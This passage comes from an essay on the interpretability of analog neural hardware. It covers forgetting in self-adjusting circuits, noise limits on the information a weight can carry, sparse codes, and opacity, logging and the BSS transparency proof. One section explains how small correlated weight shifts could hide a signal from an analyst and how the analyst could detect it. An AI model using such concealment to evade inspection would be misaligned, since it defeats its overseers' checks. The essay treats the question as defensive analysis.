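
The threshold was meant to prevent forgetting, but it would also help an interpreter. When training changes every edge, comparing conductances before and after reveals almost nothing about where a task is stored. With a threshold, training changes only some edges, and these outline the region that each task uses. The threshold also makes the error on each task alone somewhat larger. The method works only if the tasks occupy different places and the network has spare edges, which may be hard to arrange for tasks that share inputs and outputs.

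Real hardware forgets for an additional reason. When Dillavou and colleagues trained their circuit on two tasks in alternation, it never settled, although a simulation without imperfections would have found a solution to both and stayed there. The longer they trained it on one task, the worse it became at the other. They traced this to a small constant bias in each edge's adjustments, which they added to the learning rule:

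dG/dt = −γ · ∂𝒞/∂G + B

where 𝒞 is the quantity that training reduces, γ is the learning rate and B is the bias.

A smaller circuit, with two adjustable edges and one fixed edge, shows what the bias does. Many pairs of stored voltages solve a given task, and they form a line when one voltage is plotted against the other. Training quickly brings the circuit to this line and corrects any departure from it. The error is zero everywhere on the line, so training does not counter the bias there, and the bias slowly pushes the circuit along the line in one direction until a stored voltage reaches its limit. Using the measured bias and no adjustable parameters, the model predicted the circuit's errors and how far it moved in each cycle, but it predicted the exact path less accurately.

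The circuit followed the same path wherever it started, even at the solution to both tasks, so continued training had erased its history. Training also kept changing the conductances while the circuit still performed the current task, so a map of important edges made during one training session could be wrong by the next. Dillavou and colleagues developed overclamping, a training method that greatly reduces the effect of the bias and would help people interpreting the circuit as much as those using it.

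### Traces of how the device began

A trained network may also retain traces of its condition before training. In *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, Dangol (2026) finds that the overall scale of the starting conductances can affect what a network learns, depending on whether training can adjust every component.

When two resistors are connected in series between 1 volt and ground, the voltage at their junction depends only on the ratio of their conductances. Doubling both conductances therefore leaves the voltage unchanged, but if one is fixed, doubling the other changes it. For example, if both conductances are 1, the junction is at 0.5 volts, and doubling the one nearer the supply raises it to 0.67 volts.

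Training would correct that difference for the inputs it covers. But a network usually has more edges than its task has constraints, so it can reach many solutions that give the same outputs on the training inputs but different outputs elsewhere. Dangol simulated twenty networks of eight nodes, trained each from several starting scales, and compared their outputs on a grid of test inputs. When every edge was trainable, the starting scale changed the outputs by no more than rounding error. When four of the sixteen edges were fixed resistors, the outputs changed by a median of 8%. With fixed rectifiers, which conduct mainly in one direction, they changed by 12%. A single fixed rectifier had about the same effect as eight. In two networks with 50 nodes, the outputs changed by 11% to 18%.

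In a network where every edge is trainable, the starting scale leaves a different kind of trace. Idealized forms of equilibrium propagation and coupled learning keep the sum of the squared conductances constant throughout training. An analyst could calculate the untrained network's sum from the trained conductances, but knowing it wouldn't help explain the network's behavior. A clear physical trace of a network's past can therefore be irrelevant to its function. When the network includes a fixed component, the scale does affect its function, and the effect was just as strong under a third learning rule that doesn't conserve the sum.

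Laboratory circuits usually contain fixed components, so two devices with the same design and training may behave differently on new inputs because their conductances started at different levels. Neither the training data nor a surrogate that matched both devices on that data could explain the difference. The bias that Dillavou and colleagues measured would probably overwrite this trace of the starting conductances if training went on long enough, because it moves the network along the directions in which many solutions fit. The trace should therefore be clearest in devices whose training stopped soon after they learned the task.

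## What noise prevents a network from hiding

Every measurement of an analog network has limited precision, so the network could in principle depend on physical detail too fine for an analyst to see. Noise limits how fine that detail can be. If a weight fluctuates each time the network runs, the network can't reliably use differences in that weight much smaller than the fluctuation, so an analyst doesn't need to measure them. This limit doesn't apply to a digital network, because every digit of a stored weight is the same on each run and any of them could matter.

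### Bits per weight

Information theory puts a number on this. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve, and each use of a weight adds independent bell-curve noise. The information about the weight that survives one use is

½ · log₂(1 + SNR)

bits, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the weights divided by the variance of the noise. If the noise is 5% of the weights' spread, SNR is 1/0.05² = 400, and the formula gives about 4.3 bits. That is as much information as a choice among 20 equally likely values. Halving the noise adds about one bit. At the 5% level, the 65,536 weights of one HERMES core would carry about 35 kilobytes of usable information, while a file with 32 bits per weight takes up 262 kilobytes. A careful readout of a crossbar can reach this precision.

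The noise that limits what a network can hide is the noise left after the network's own averaging. Many image classifiers apply the same weight at hundreds of positions in a picture. If a network averages 1,000 uses of a weight, each with fresh noise, the usable information in that weight rises from 4.3 to 9.3 bits. The analyst then has to measure the weight more precisely, but can also average repeated reads.

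The noise level also differs between devices and shifts with temperature and age, as *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a device runs cooler and with less noise than when the analyst tested it, the network may be able to use finer detail, so it is safest to measure down to the lowest noise level the device is likely to reach.

### What noise does to memory

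Without noise, a single continuous signal could hold unlimited information in its endless digits. This matters most for recurrent networks, which use their activations from one step as inputs to the next. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that idealized recurrent networks can perform computations that need unlimited memory.

Later that decade, Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even a tiny amount of noise removes this ability. They considered networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it, and that must be right with at least some fixed probability above ½. Under mild conditions on the noise, such a network can do only what a finite automaton can do, which is to move among a fixed number of internal states as it reads. A finite automaton needs only two states to tell whether a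 string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether strings of every length contain equally many 0s and 1s, because the difference between the two counts could exceed any fixed number of states. The theorem also covers spiking networks and mixtures of analog and digital parts.

They also proved that noise limits how much a network can memorize. A network's VC-dimension is the largest number of inputs it could label in every possible way, given suitable weights. For noisy feedforward networks, the VC-dimension has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how large the network is after its first hidden layer.

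These results rule out a network hiding information in the thousandth digit of a voltage, but they don't make the network understandable. An ordinary laptop is also a finite automaton, and the network's automaton may likewise have an astronomical number of states.

In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved a stricter limit for Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces very large jumps. A recurrent network with such noise in every unit can't reliably detect whether a long string began with a 0. At each step, the noise has at least a small probability c of moving the network to a state unrelated to its previous one. Any difference between two histories therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − c per step. If c is 0.01, a network that has to be right 75% of the time can't base its answer on anything more than 69 steps back.

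In well-built hardware, c can be extremely small. If it is one in a trillion, the same calculation allows a memory of about 700 billion steps, or eight days at a million steps per second. The theorem guarantees that a recurrent device will eventually forget an input, but an analyst can't assume that it has forgotten one from yesterday. If the noise can never move a signal by more than a small fixed distance, Maass and Orponen showed that a suitable network can carry out any finite-automaton task without error.

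Feedforward networks avoid the problem because they don't have to hold a memory indefinitely. Maass and Sontag describe how to protect a feedforward network of on/off units from noise. The designer multiplies all weights and thresholds by the same large factor, which pushes each unit so far toward fully on or fully off that noise rarely changes its output.

### Small shifts that add up

Noise prevents a network from relying on details that change from run to run, but training can still exploit fixed device mismatch. Thompson's tone detector gave a steady output even though it relied on a physical effect that nobody has identified. Noise therefore limits how precisely an analyst has to measure each quantity, but not which quantities matter.

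A figure in bits per weight can also be misleading, because shifts too small to see in any one weight can have a large combined effect. Suppose a column has 10,000 weights, each with independent run-to-run noise σ, and every input is 1. The noise partly cancels, so the sum fluctuates by σ√10,000 = 100σ. If every weight shifts upward by 0.1σ, a single reading of one weight would almost never reveal the shift, but the sum moves by 1,000σ, or ten times its noise. By the formula above, random shifts of this size carry only 0.007 bits per weight, but 10,000 of them carry about 72 bits, enough for a hidden instruction.

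An analyst can still detect the shift without measuring any weight more precisely. If the analyst reads each weight once, with an error of σ, and adds up the readings, the sum is accurate to within 100σ, so the shift of 1,000σ is obvious. The shift usually survives rounding too. If the weights are spread over many values and the analyst rounds each to the nearest multiple of σ, the shift moves about one weight in ten over a rounding boundary. About a thousand weights then each gain σ, so the sum still rises by about 1,000σ. Rounding would hide the shift only in special cases, such as when all the weights have the same value.

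A digital copy made from single readings of the weights gets each sum wrong by about as much as the device's own noise on one run, provided the reading errors are independent and the input wasn't chosen to exploit them. In this form, the noise-floor argument is defensible, but it justifies only imprecise measurement, not discarding small differences between weights as meaningless.

Finding the right sum is harder when the shifts have mixed signs. Suppose half the weights move up by 0.1σ and half move down, in an arbitrary pattern. An input with the same pattern of +1s and −1s still moves the sum by 1,000σ, enough to reveal the shift in a single run. An input with a random pattern typically moves it by only 10σ, a tenth of the noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, too many to try one by one.

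The search is easy if the analyst measured the weights before a suspicious round of training. Reading each weight 100 more times reduces the random error to 0.1σ, the same size as the shift. The analyst can then get the direction of the shift right for about 84% of the weights, provided the earlier measurements were much more precise than 0.1σ and drift does not spoil the comparison. An input built from this pattern moves the sum by about 680σ, nearly seven times its noise. Without those measurements, the analyst has to look for inputs that make the network do something unexpected, as with a digital network. Noise does not make this search much harder, since the analyst can run it on the digital copy.

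### Feedback and amplification

Some circuits amplify tiny differences, but this doesn't let a network recover detail from below the noise, because they amplify the noise too. Suppose a feedback loop doubles any difference in its state at each step and adds fresh noise of size σ each time. After ten steps, a starting difference of 0.1σ has grown to about 100σ, while the accumulated noise has reached about 590σ. The difference is still only about a sixth of the noise, and more steps don't improve the ratio.

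A loop that keeps a running total is more effective. If a component adds a constant 0.1σ at every step, after 10,000 steps the total has moved by 1,000σ while the noise has grown to only 100σ. The arithmetic is the same as for the 10,000 weights, with steps in place of weights. The small bias that Dillavou and colleagues found in their self-adjusting circuit accumulated this way until it determined the circuit's final state.

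Amplification makes single runs hard to predict. Twenty doublings turn an error of one part in a million into an error as large as the signal. An analyst can't predict future noise from earlier measurements, so for a circuit that amplifies errors this much, they can predict only how often each outcome will occur.

### When unexplained variation is not noise

The noise-floor argument applies only to physical randomness, but analysts tend to call whatever their model fails to explain "noise" too. *Lurking in the Noise*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the danger with a story about a biologist whose model of a bacterium explains 90% of the variation in protein production. The biologist dismisses the other 10% as noise. Part of it comes from a folded strand of RNA that opens when heated and switches on protective proteins, so the bacterium survives heat sterilization and kills the biologist.

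The post argues that training, like evolution, shapes everything that affects performance, including the parts that a clean explanation leaves out. That is too broad a claim about neural networks. Turner, Wu and Batson found accidental connections in a small language model that only made its predictions worse. But the warning about leaving parts out applies strongly to analog devices, because researchers can easily blame real noise when their model of the device is poor.

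Repeated runs of the same input can separate run-to-run noise from the effects of unmodeled causes, as they do for a surrogate model. But an unmodeled cause can also look like noise if the runs differed in something nobody controlled, such as the preceding input. Varying the order of inputs and the temperature would help expose such causes.

### What training with noise does to a network

Noise also affects how a network organizes its computation. Engineers often add simulated noise during training so that a network will tolerate real noise. These networks may be easier or harder to interpret than ordinary ones, depending on how they tolerate it.

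Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, looked for the mechanism in small simulated image classifiers with two hidden layers of 300 units each. They added noise to each unit's output. Noise shared by a whole layer cancels in a unit of the next layer if that unit's incoming weights sum to zero. When Duque and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed these sums toward zero, the shared noise had no visible effect on accuracy.

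Independent noise doesn't cancel as completely. The units in these networks used a sigmoid function, which maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat at the ends. A disturbance of 0.1 changes the output by about 0.025 when the input is 0, but by less than 0.002 when the input is 4. Training with noise moved the units toward the flat ends, as in the construction by Maass and Sontag. Duque and colleagues then trained networks without noise but with penalties that encouraged the same behavior. They also had to penalize large weights, because otherwise training moved the units to the flat ends by enlarging the weights, which also amplified the noise.

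With independent noise as large as a unit's whole range, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 4.77% in the penalized network and 41.52% in an ordinary one. On pictures of clothing, the losses were 7.22% and 53.86%. Without noise, the penalty lowered accuracy on digits from 98.06% to 95.62%, and networks trained with noise lost a similar amount.

*Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) found that the type of noise matters. The study trained separate networks, each with noise added to a single layer. When the noise had a fixed size, networks learned larger weights, which made their signals larger relative to the noise. This effect was strongest with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals to a standard range. The average weights were then 13 to 51 times as large as in networks whose weights couldn't exceed 1. A crossbar limits how large the weights can get because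 its cells have a maximum conductance.

When the noise instead multiplied each signal by a random factor, networks with batch normalization learned something close to a binary code, with one cluster of activations near zero and others far from it. Zero stays zero when multiplied, so the next layers could still tell the clusters apart. Replacing all the values in a cluster with a single number barely changed the accuracy. Some layers tolerated random factors with a standard deviation of ten billion while the network lost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on an image task.

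Real hardware is unlikely to produce such extreme codes. When Borras and colleagues applied multiplicative noise to every layer at once, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a standard deviation below 1. The final layers have to decode the binary signals, which they can't do when they are noisy themselves.

Their method could also help an analyst decide which layers to measure most carefully. They define a layer's midpoint noise level as the amount of noise that brings accuracy halfway down to chance. A layer with a low midpoint depends on fine detail, so its weights are worth reading more times. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* presents the method as a way to find a network's weak spots. Borras and colleagues used the midpoint levels to decide how many times to repeat each layer's computation before averaging the results. In one digit classifier,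 redistributing a fixed number of repetitions toward the sensitive layers raised accuracy from 68.2% to 87.1%.

A network adapted to one noise level may work poorly at another. Wang and colleagues drew a new noise level at random during training instead of keeping it fixed. They scored the results over a wide range of noise levels as a percentage of the best that ordinary noise training could achieve at each level separately. The score rose from 72.3% to 97.3% on a common image task and from 38.5% to 89.9% on a harder one. An analyst who studies a network at an unusual noise level could see failures that wouldn't occur in normal use.

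### Sparse codes or redundant ones

Units that are almost fully on or off are easy to read, but their meaning can still be unclear. The best evidence that noise can also give units clearer meanings comes from *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), in which Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active for any one image.

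The explanation depends on the neurons' activation function, ReLU, which passes on positive signals and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron far below zero blocks noise completely, while one near zero lets some through. Training therefore produces neurons that stay well below zero until the pattern they detect appears, and then rise far above it. Two neurons that respond to the same pattern also pass on the same noise, so training favors neurons that specialize. Many neurons came to detect edges or small spots in the images, much like cells in the visual system.

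Bricken and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model with three layers. Training with noise reduced the share of active neurons from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. Activity stayed sparse after they removed the noise, and the model predicted text about as well as one trained without noise. Sparse autoencoders try to create sparse activity after training, so a network that already has it might be easier to analyze. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise could also reduce the number of neurons with several unrelated meanings, but they didn't measure this.

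Noise did not make networks with sigmoid units sparse, which fits the finding by Duque and colleagues that such units move to both ends of their range. Most of the experiments added noise to the input, whereas analog hardware adds it throughout the network. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only deeper inside a three-layer network, training enlarged the earlier weights instead. AlexNet, an older image classifier, lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new images and never recovered them.

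But noise could also lead training to spread information over many units, because averaging the outputs of k units with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √k. Maass and Orponen note that most methods for building reliable systems from noisy parts rely on such replication. Bricken and colleagues point out that certain models of memory become less sparse as noise increases, because they average over more stored patterns.

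Patching takes many more runs when a signal is redundant. If 100 units carry the same signal, changing one has only a hundredth of the effect of changing them all, and detecting an effect that small takes 10,000 times as many runs. If the units are exact copies, their activations rise and fall together, so an analyst can patch them as a group. Patching is harder when each unit carries parts of many signals, because changing any group then disturbs the other signals. Redundancy makes probing easier, because a few taps are enough to read a signal that many units share.

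A code can be both sparse and redundant, for example if each signal uses 50 of 10,000 units. Whether noise pushes a network more toward sparsity or redundancy probably depends on the activation function, how much the weights can grow, and how much of the noise the units share. To test this directly, researchers could train the same network with and without realistic hardware noise, fit sparse autoencoders to both versions, and compare how many features have clear meanings and how many units each feature uses.

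### Hardware that favors local computation

Seet and colleagues approach the same problem through hardware design. In their view, a system is easier to explain when each of its functions has its own place. Superposition prevents this separation in ordinary neural networks.

They compare neural networks with simpler models that keep features apart. A generalized additive model predicts an outcome as

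y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

so anyone can plot each function f and see what its feature contributes. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and an analyst can follow its decisions from start to finish. On data arranged in tables, large collections of such trees often outperform neural networks. For images and language, though, the interactions among features matter too much.

Seet and colleagues argue that graphics processors encourage distributed models because they move huge amounts of data quickly between all parts of a network. Hardware with slow, narrow connections would force designers to keep computations local, and each node would have to do more to compensate. They cite the brain as a precedent, since its connections are far slower than electronic ones. They also cite a training method that made small networks more modular, and only slightly less accurate, by penalizing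 long connections.

By this standard they see little promise in analog electronics, which is why they look at more exotic hardware. They rate each type by how complex a function one node can compute for a given amount of communication, among other criteria:

| Hardware | Complexity per unit of communication | Delay | Noise | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital electronic | Low | Very low | Low | Standard |
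| Analog electronic | Low | Very low | Moderate | Exists |
| Electrochemical | High | Moderate | High | Speculative |
| Chemical diffusion | High | High | High | Speculative |
| Large-scale mechanical | High | Very high | Very low | Exists |
| Molecular mechanical | High | Low | High | Speculative |

Since analog circuits communicate as fast as digital ones and their nodes are about as simple, designers have little reason to make analog networks more local. Training them also requires resource-intensive conversions to digital form. Seet and colleagues are most hopeful about molecular machines, which would compute by changing shape, but nobody can manufacture them yet.

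Locality may not be enough to make a network interpretable, since the brain is local and still very hard to explain. Seet and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the complicated functions that individual neurons compute, and propose penalizing complicated interactions in artificial nodes. Without such a penalty, local hardware might only move the difficulty from the connections into the nodes.

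Their doubts about locality apply well to crossbars, where every row connects to every column, but less well to self-adjusting resistor networks, where each resistor connects only two nodes. Training these networks also produced walls and corridors that Guzman and colleagues could see on a map, although the currents still settled across the whole network at once.

Seet and colleagues also object that noise makes it hard to identify the precise states behind a behavior. Noise does force an analyst to repeat measurements. But when a network behaves reliably despite its noise, the states behind that behavior can't be more precise than the noise allows, so an explanation doesn't need more precision than that.

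## Is a device that never repeats itself opaque in principle?

Noise limits how much detail an analog network can use, but it also makes every run unique. An analyst who asks why the network gave a particular answer last month can't bring that run back. This suggests an argument that analog networks are opaque in principle:

1. Nobody can run an analog network twice in exactly the same way.
2. After a run, observers therefore know only what they recorded, and no recording is complete.
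3. Explaining an output requires complete knowledge of the internal events that produced it.
4. So nobody can fully explain any output of an analog network.

The first two premises are close to the truth. The argument rests mainly on the third, which is too strong as stated. Replaying a calculation on a digital chip reproduces the bits but not the motion of each electron, and nobody considers a pocket calculator unexplained for that reason. The premise is plausible only if it is restricted to the *relevant* events, and the argument then depends on whether the lost events were relevant to the output.

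### Different kinds of opacity

The best-known definition of opacity already includes relevance. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an observer who doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and as *essentially* opaque if the observer's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the observer. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

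Humphreys was writing about digital computer simulations, which perform too many steps for any group of people to check. By this definition, large digital networks are essentially opaque to humans too. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity can come in degrees, so analog networks could still be more opaque than digital ones.

Analog devices can also be opaque because some of their noise goes unrecorded. Someone with unlimited memory and patience could follow every step of a digital run, but these wouldn't help them recover a fluctuation that nobody recorded. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from the observer's limitations, and unrecorded noise seems a clear example.

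Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) classifies opacity by what the observer doesn't know. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data involved. An observer can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons. Someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would still not know that this had corrupted the data, and rerunning the program on a healthy machine wouldn't reveal it either.

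Creel discusses digital systems, but the distinction is just as useful for analog ones:

| Kind of transparency | What the observer knows about an analog network | What changes when runs don't repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The rules that turn inputs into outputs | Analysts need more runs, and some rules give only probabilities |
| Structural | How the physical parts carry out those rules | Analysts have to average their measurements and correct for drift |
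| Run | What happened on one occasion | Whatever nobody recorded is lost |

Non-repeatability therefore makes the first two kinds of transparency harder to achieve, but it can make only the third impossible. Device-specific networks complicate this slightly because they have no code apart from the hardware, so knowing a network's structure includes knowing facts about its particular chip. In Thompson's tone detector, for example, a stray capacitance that would be a fault in a digital computer may have been part of how the circuit worked.

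General knowledge of a system and knowledge of a single run can't substitute for each other. Creel points out that a program may have one path that is easy to trace, such as one that leads to an error message, while the rest is too complex to follow. Conversely, an analyst may know from thousands of patching experiments what a component usually does, but not what it did in a particular run. Engineers mostly want the general explanation, while a person affected by a decision usually wants the specific one.

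### Explaining one output after the fact

Suppose a bank uses an analog network to score loan applications and rejects those that score below zero. An application's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rejected applicant asks for an explanation three months later.

With a digital network, the bank could recover every activation by rerunning the application with the same model file and settings, provided it also reproduced the order of additions, which can vary between runs. With the analog network, it can only process the application many more times and see how the scores are distributed. There are three possibilities.

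If the average score is −1.5, the network rejects the application in 99.9% of runs. Noise made almost no difference, so the bank can explain the rejection without the details it lost, using only the application and the weights, as it would for a digital network.

If the average is −0.1, the network rejects the application in 58% of runs. The correct explanation for a rejection is that the application was borderline and noise decided the result. The bank can't say which fluctuation was responsible, but the applicant learns the most important fact, that another run could easily have gone the other way. A digital network would give the same application the same result every time, but its reason for putting the application on one side of the line might be no better.

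If the average is +0.5, the network rejects the application in only 16% of runs, so noise changed its usual answer in this one. The bank should reverse the decision, and its engineers may want to know where the disturbance arose. If nobody recorded anything inside the network during the run, they will never find out. A narrower version of the opacity argument is therefore correct. When noise determines an output and nobody recorded where it entered, part of the cause can't be recovered.

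The operator can make such cases rarer by processing each application several times and using the mean score. If the average scores of different applications are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2, noise changes the usual answer in about 8% of single runs. Averaging 16 runs reduces this to 2% but takes 16 times as much energy, so it makes sense mainly for scores close to zero.

Drift is a further obstacle because the conductances may change enough in three months to alter the average score. Rerunning the application on the device would then measure its current behavior rather than its behavior at the time of the decision. The bank would need a digital copy based on weights measured near the date of the decision.

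### What a log can restore

In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) suggest that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case. When the problem is unrecorded noise, the solution is to keep a log during the run, since a better theory of the network won't help.

Suppose the bank recorded a score of −0.3 for an application whose average score is +0.5, so noise lowered the score by 0.8. The network's two stages add independent noise to the score, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3. The best estimate divides the 0.8 in proportion to the variances, which attributes 0.51 to the first stage and 0.29 to the second, each with an uncertainty of 0.24, so the engineers are unsure which stage was mainly responsible. If the bank had also recorded the signal between the stages, they could calculate both contributions almost exactly.

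On crossbar chips that digitize the signals between layers, the main difficulty in logging is storage. BERT-base multiplies activations by stored weights at six points in each of its 12 layers, producing about 83,000 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a log of one 512-token passage would take 42 megabytes, whereas replaying a digital run requires only the model file and a few kilobytes of text.

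An analyst can use such a log to estimate the noise in each layer on a given run. A digital copy of each layer calculates what the layer should have produced from the recorded inputs. The difference between this result and the recorded output is the layer's noise, plus any error in the copy. Adding these differences back into the copy makes it reproduce the original run to within the precision of the converters. The analyst can then remove the noise from one layer at a time to find out which layer's noise changed the decision.

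The reconstruction becomes less reliable when the analyst changes the input. Noise from the output circuitry would have been the same for a different input, but the effect of a fluctuating weight depends on the signal it multiplies. A weight that is briefly too high by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output if its input is 1, and nothing if its input is 0. The log records only the total effect on each column, so the analyst can't tell from it what the same fluctuations would have done to another application. If the applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed that day's result, the bank can give only a probability, whereas with a digital network it could give a definite answer.

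A useful log would also include the temperature, the supply voltage, the time since programming and the preceding inputs, since any of these may affect the output. An all-analog accelerator would have to use extra energy to convert signals just for the log. To limit this energy use, the operator could convert signals in a random sample of runs, or keep each recording briefly and save it only if something goes wrong, as flight recorders do. Sampling would show how often each layer causes trouble, but it would usually miss the run that someone later asks about.

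Creel observes that even a simple digital calculation happens too fast for people to follow, but they can understand it afterward from the code and the logs. Understanding an analog network depends more on the logs, because the code and the input alone don't determine what happens during a run.

### The argument from non-repeatability

In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) give the most direct statement of the view that non-repeatability harms explainability. They distinguish two levels of explanation. At the level of information processing, an explanation identifies the states and transitions that led to an outcome. Continuous signals make these hard to pinpoint, and noise makes a decision harder to trace and verify. They consider digital systems more explainable at this level because their states are discrete and well defined. At the level of the whole system,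 an explanation describes how the main parts work together.

The argument that such a device is opaque is strongest when it concerns verification. If a company explains a digital network's decision, an expert for the other side can run the same model on another computer and check every activation. A device-specific network has no equivalent copy, and running the original again produces different activations, so the expert has to rely on the company's log. Statistical tests could show whether each layer's recorded output is plausible given its input and usual noise, but someone who knew the noise well could invent a plausible log. A tamper-proof recorder would reduce this problem, although the expert would still have to trust the recorder.

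Kiener and colleagues connect this to responsibility. On a common view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. Nobody can foresee the noise in a single run, but operators can measure in advance how often noise changes the output, which is probably enough to hold them responsible for using the device. Human oversight is harder in practice. Because analog devices may behave differently from one another or deteriorate, operators would need simple tolerances, on-the-spot checks and clear rules for escalating a problem.

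Kiener and colleagues are more hopeful about modularity. The brain has specialized regions for tasks such as vision and memory, so hardware that closely imitated it would need separate modules too, and these might also be necessary to limit the effects of noise. Modules would make the whole system easier to understand, for much the same reason that Seet and colleagues favor local computation. Kiener and colleagues think this broader understanding matters more than tracing individual computations when the worry is that an AI system will develop unexpected and dangerous abilities, because such abilities belong to the system or its modules. They leave open whether understanding the whole can make up for what can't be understood at the lower level.

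The weakness of this half is that modularity comes from the design and has little to do with analog signals. Engineers can build modular digital networks, and most analog accelerators run the same kinds of network as digital ones. But if engineers built modular analog systems, the modules would help at both levels. The connections between modules are natural places to record signals, and an analyst could use those recordings to trace a wrong output to one module, even without a record of what happened inside it.

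### A proof that seems to favor analog machines

Gitta Kutyniok, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote a mathematical argument that appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) show that for some problems an idealized analog machine can meet a transparency requirement that no digital computer can.

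They represent digital computers by Turing machines, which read and write symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. A Turing machine can't hold a number with endless digits, such as π, so it works with a sequence of fractions that get closer and closer:

|r_k − x| ≤ 2^(−k)

Here x is the number and r_k is the k-th fraction in the sequence. A Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine holds any real number as a single object and adds, multiplies and compares such numbers exactly, with each operation taking one step. Boche and colleagues use BSS machines as a model of ideal analog computing, though they acknowledge that no such model is generally accepted.

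"Transparent" has a narrow meaning in their proof. An implementation is transparent if running an algorithm on the machine doesn't change the function that the algorithm is supposed to compute. A Turing machine represents a number by a sequence of fractions that approach it, and many sequences can represent the same number. Its program is transparent if the answer depends only on the number and not on which sequence represents it. BSS machines use the number itself, so they don't have this problem. A function therefore has a transparent implementation on either type of machine exactly when that machine can compute it.

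This condition has little to do with whether anyone understands the computation. A network with billions of parameters could be transparent in this sense even if no one who studied it understood it. Boche and colleagues treat the condition as a minimum requirement for transparency in the legal sense, which means that the people affected by a decision can see the factors behind it.

Their example is the inverse problem, which arises when a medical scanner reconstructs an image from too few measurements. Many images would fit the measurements, so the software looks for a simple one. One method, basis pursuit, solves

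minimize |x₁| + … + |x_N|  subject to  ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y the measurements, A a matrix that describes the scanner, and ε the permitted error.

A problem with two unknowns and one measurement shows where digital computers can fail. If the measurement is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, then a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ must be at least 0.9. When a₁ is 1 and a₂ is very slightly smaller, the best solution is x = (0.9, 0). When a₂ is very slightly larger, the solution jumps to about (0, 0.9). The program therefore has to determine which of the two coefficients is larger, even though they may agree in every digit it has read so far. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) cites the result that no Turing machine can always decide whether a number is negative, zero or positive. A BSS machine can decide this because it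 compares numbers exactly.

Boche and colleagues report that, when ε is fixed between 0 and ¼, no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit for every scanner matrix and measurement, or even approximate every solution beyond a certain accuracy. A BSS machine can solve it for real numbers, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. BSS machines can't compute square roots, so they can't carry out a related method that involves one, but they can carry out a version without square roots. Boche, Böck and colleagues (2022) also proved, in *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making*, that only a BSS machine can decide whether a noisy communication channel is good enough to track an unstable machine from a distance.

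Real analog hardware lacks the ability these proofs depend on. Suppose a₁ and a₂ differ by 0.001, and an analog circuit compares them with independent noise of 0.01 on each. The circuit picks the larger one only 53% of the time, so the reconstructed image switches between two very different solutions from run to run. A 32-bit digital processor would always get this comparison right. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that noise may make exact processing impossible, and that a BSS machine restricted to approximations would face essentially the same limits as a Turing machine.

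Boche and Pohl give another example of how exactness can have little practical value. When a capacitor charged to 1 volt discharges through a resistor, its voltage after time t is e^(−t/RC) volts, where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. When t equals RC, the voltage is 0.3678794… volts, with digits that never end or settle into a repeating pattern. A Turing machine can calculate as many of these digits as anyone asks for, but it can never finish writing them all out. The real circuit produces the exact voltage, but a voltmeter with an error of 1 millivolt gives only about three digits.

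The proof is also of limited relevance to opacity because the difference between the machines concerns finding a solver that works for all cases of a problem. Boche and colleagues also prove that a machine of either type can compute a trained network's output if it can compute the activation function. An interpreter usually starts with a trained network, where the advantage no longer applies.

Second, their own standard is difficult for real analog devices to meet. They argue that factors outside the mathematical description of a problem must not influence the result, because transparency could then no longer be guaranteed. Thermal noise and room temperature are such factors. Taken strictly, the standard therefore supports Kiener and colleagues' practical worry about noisy hardware, even though they cite the BSS result as theoretical support for analog AI.

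### Complete access to a microprocessor

The opacity argument also depends on the assumption that exact repeats would provide the missing explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested something close to this assumption by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers and game consoles.

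The researchers used a simulation detailed enough to run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. It was based on microscope images of the chip and included all 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. The simulation was deterministic and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The researchers could also change anything in it, so they had about as much access as anyone interpreting analog hardware could want.

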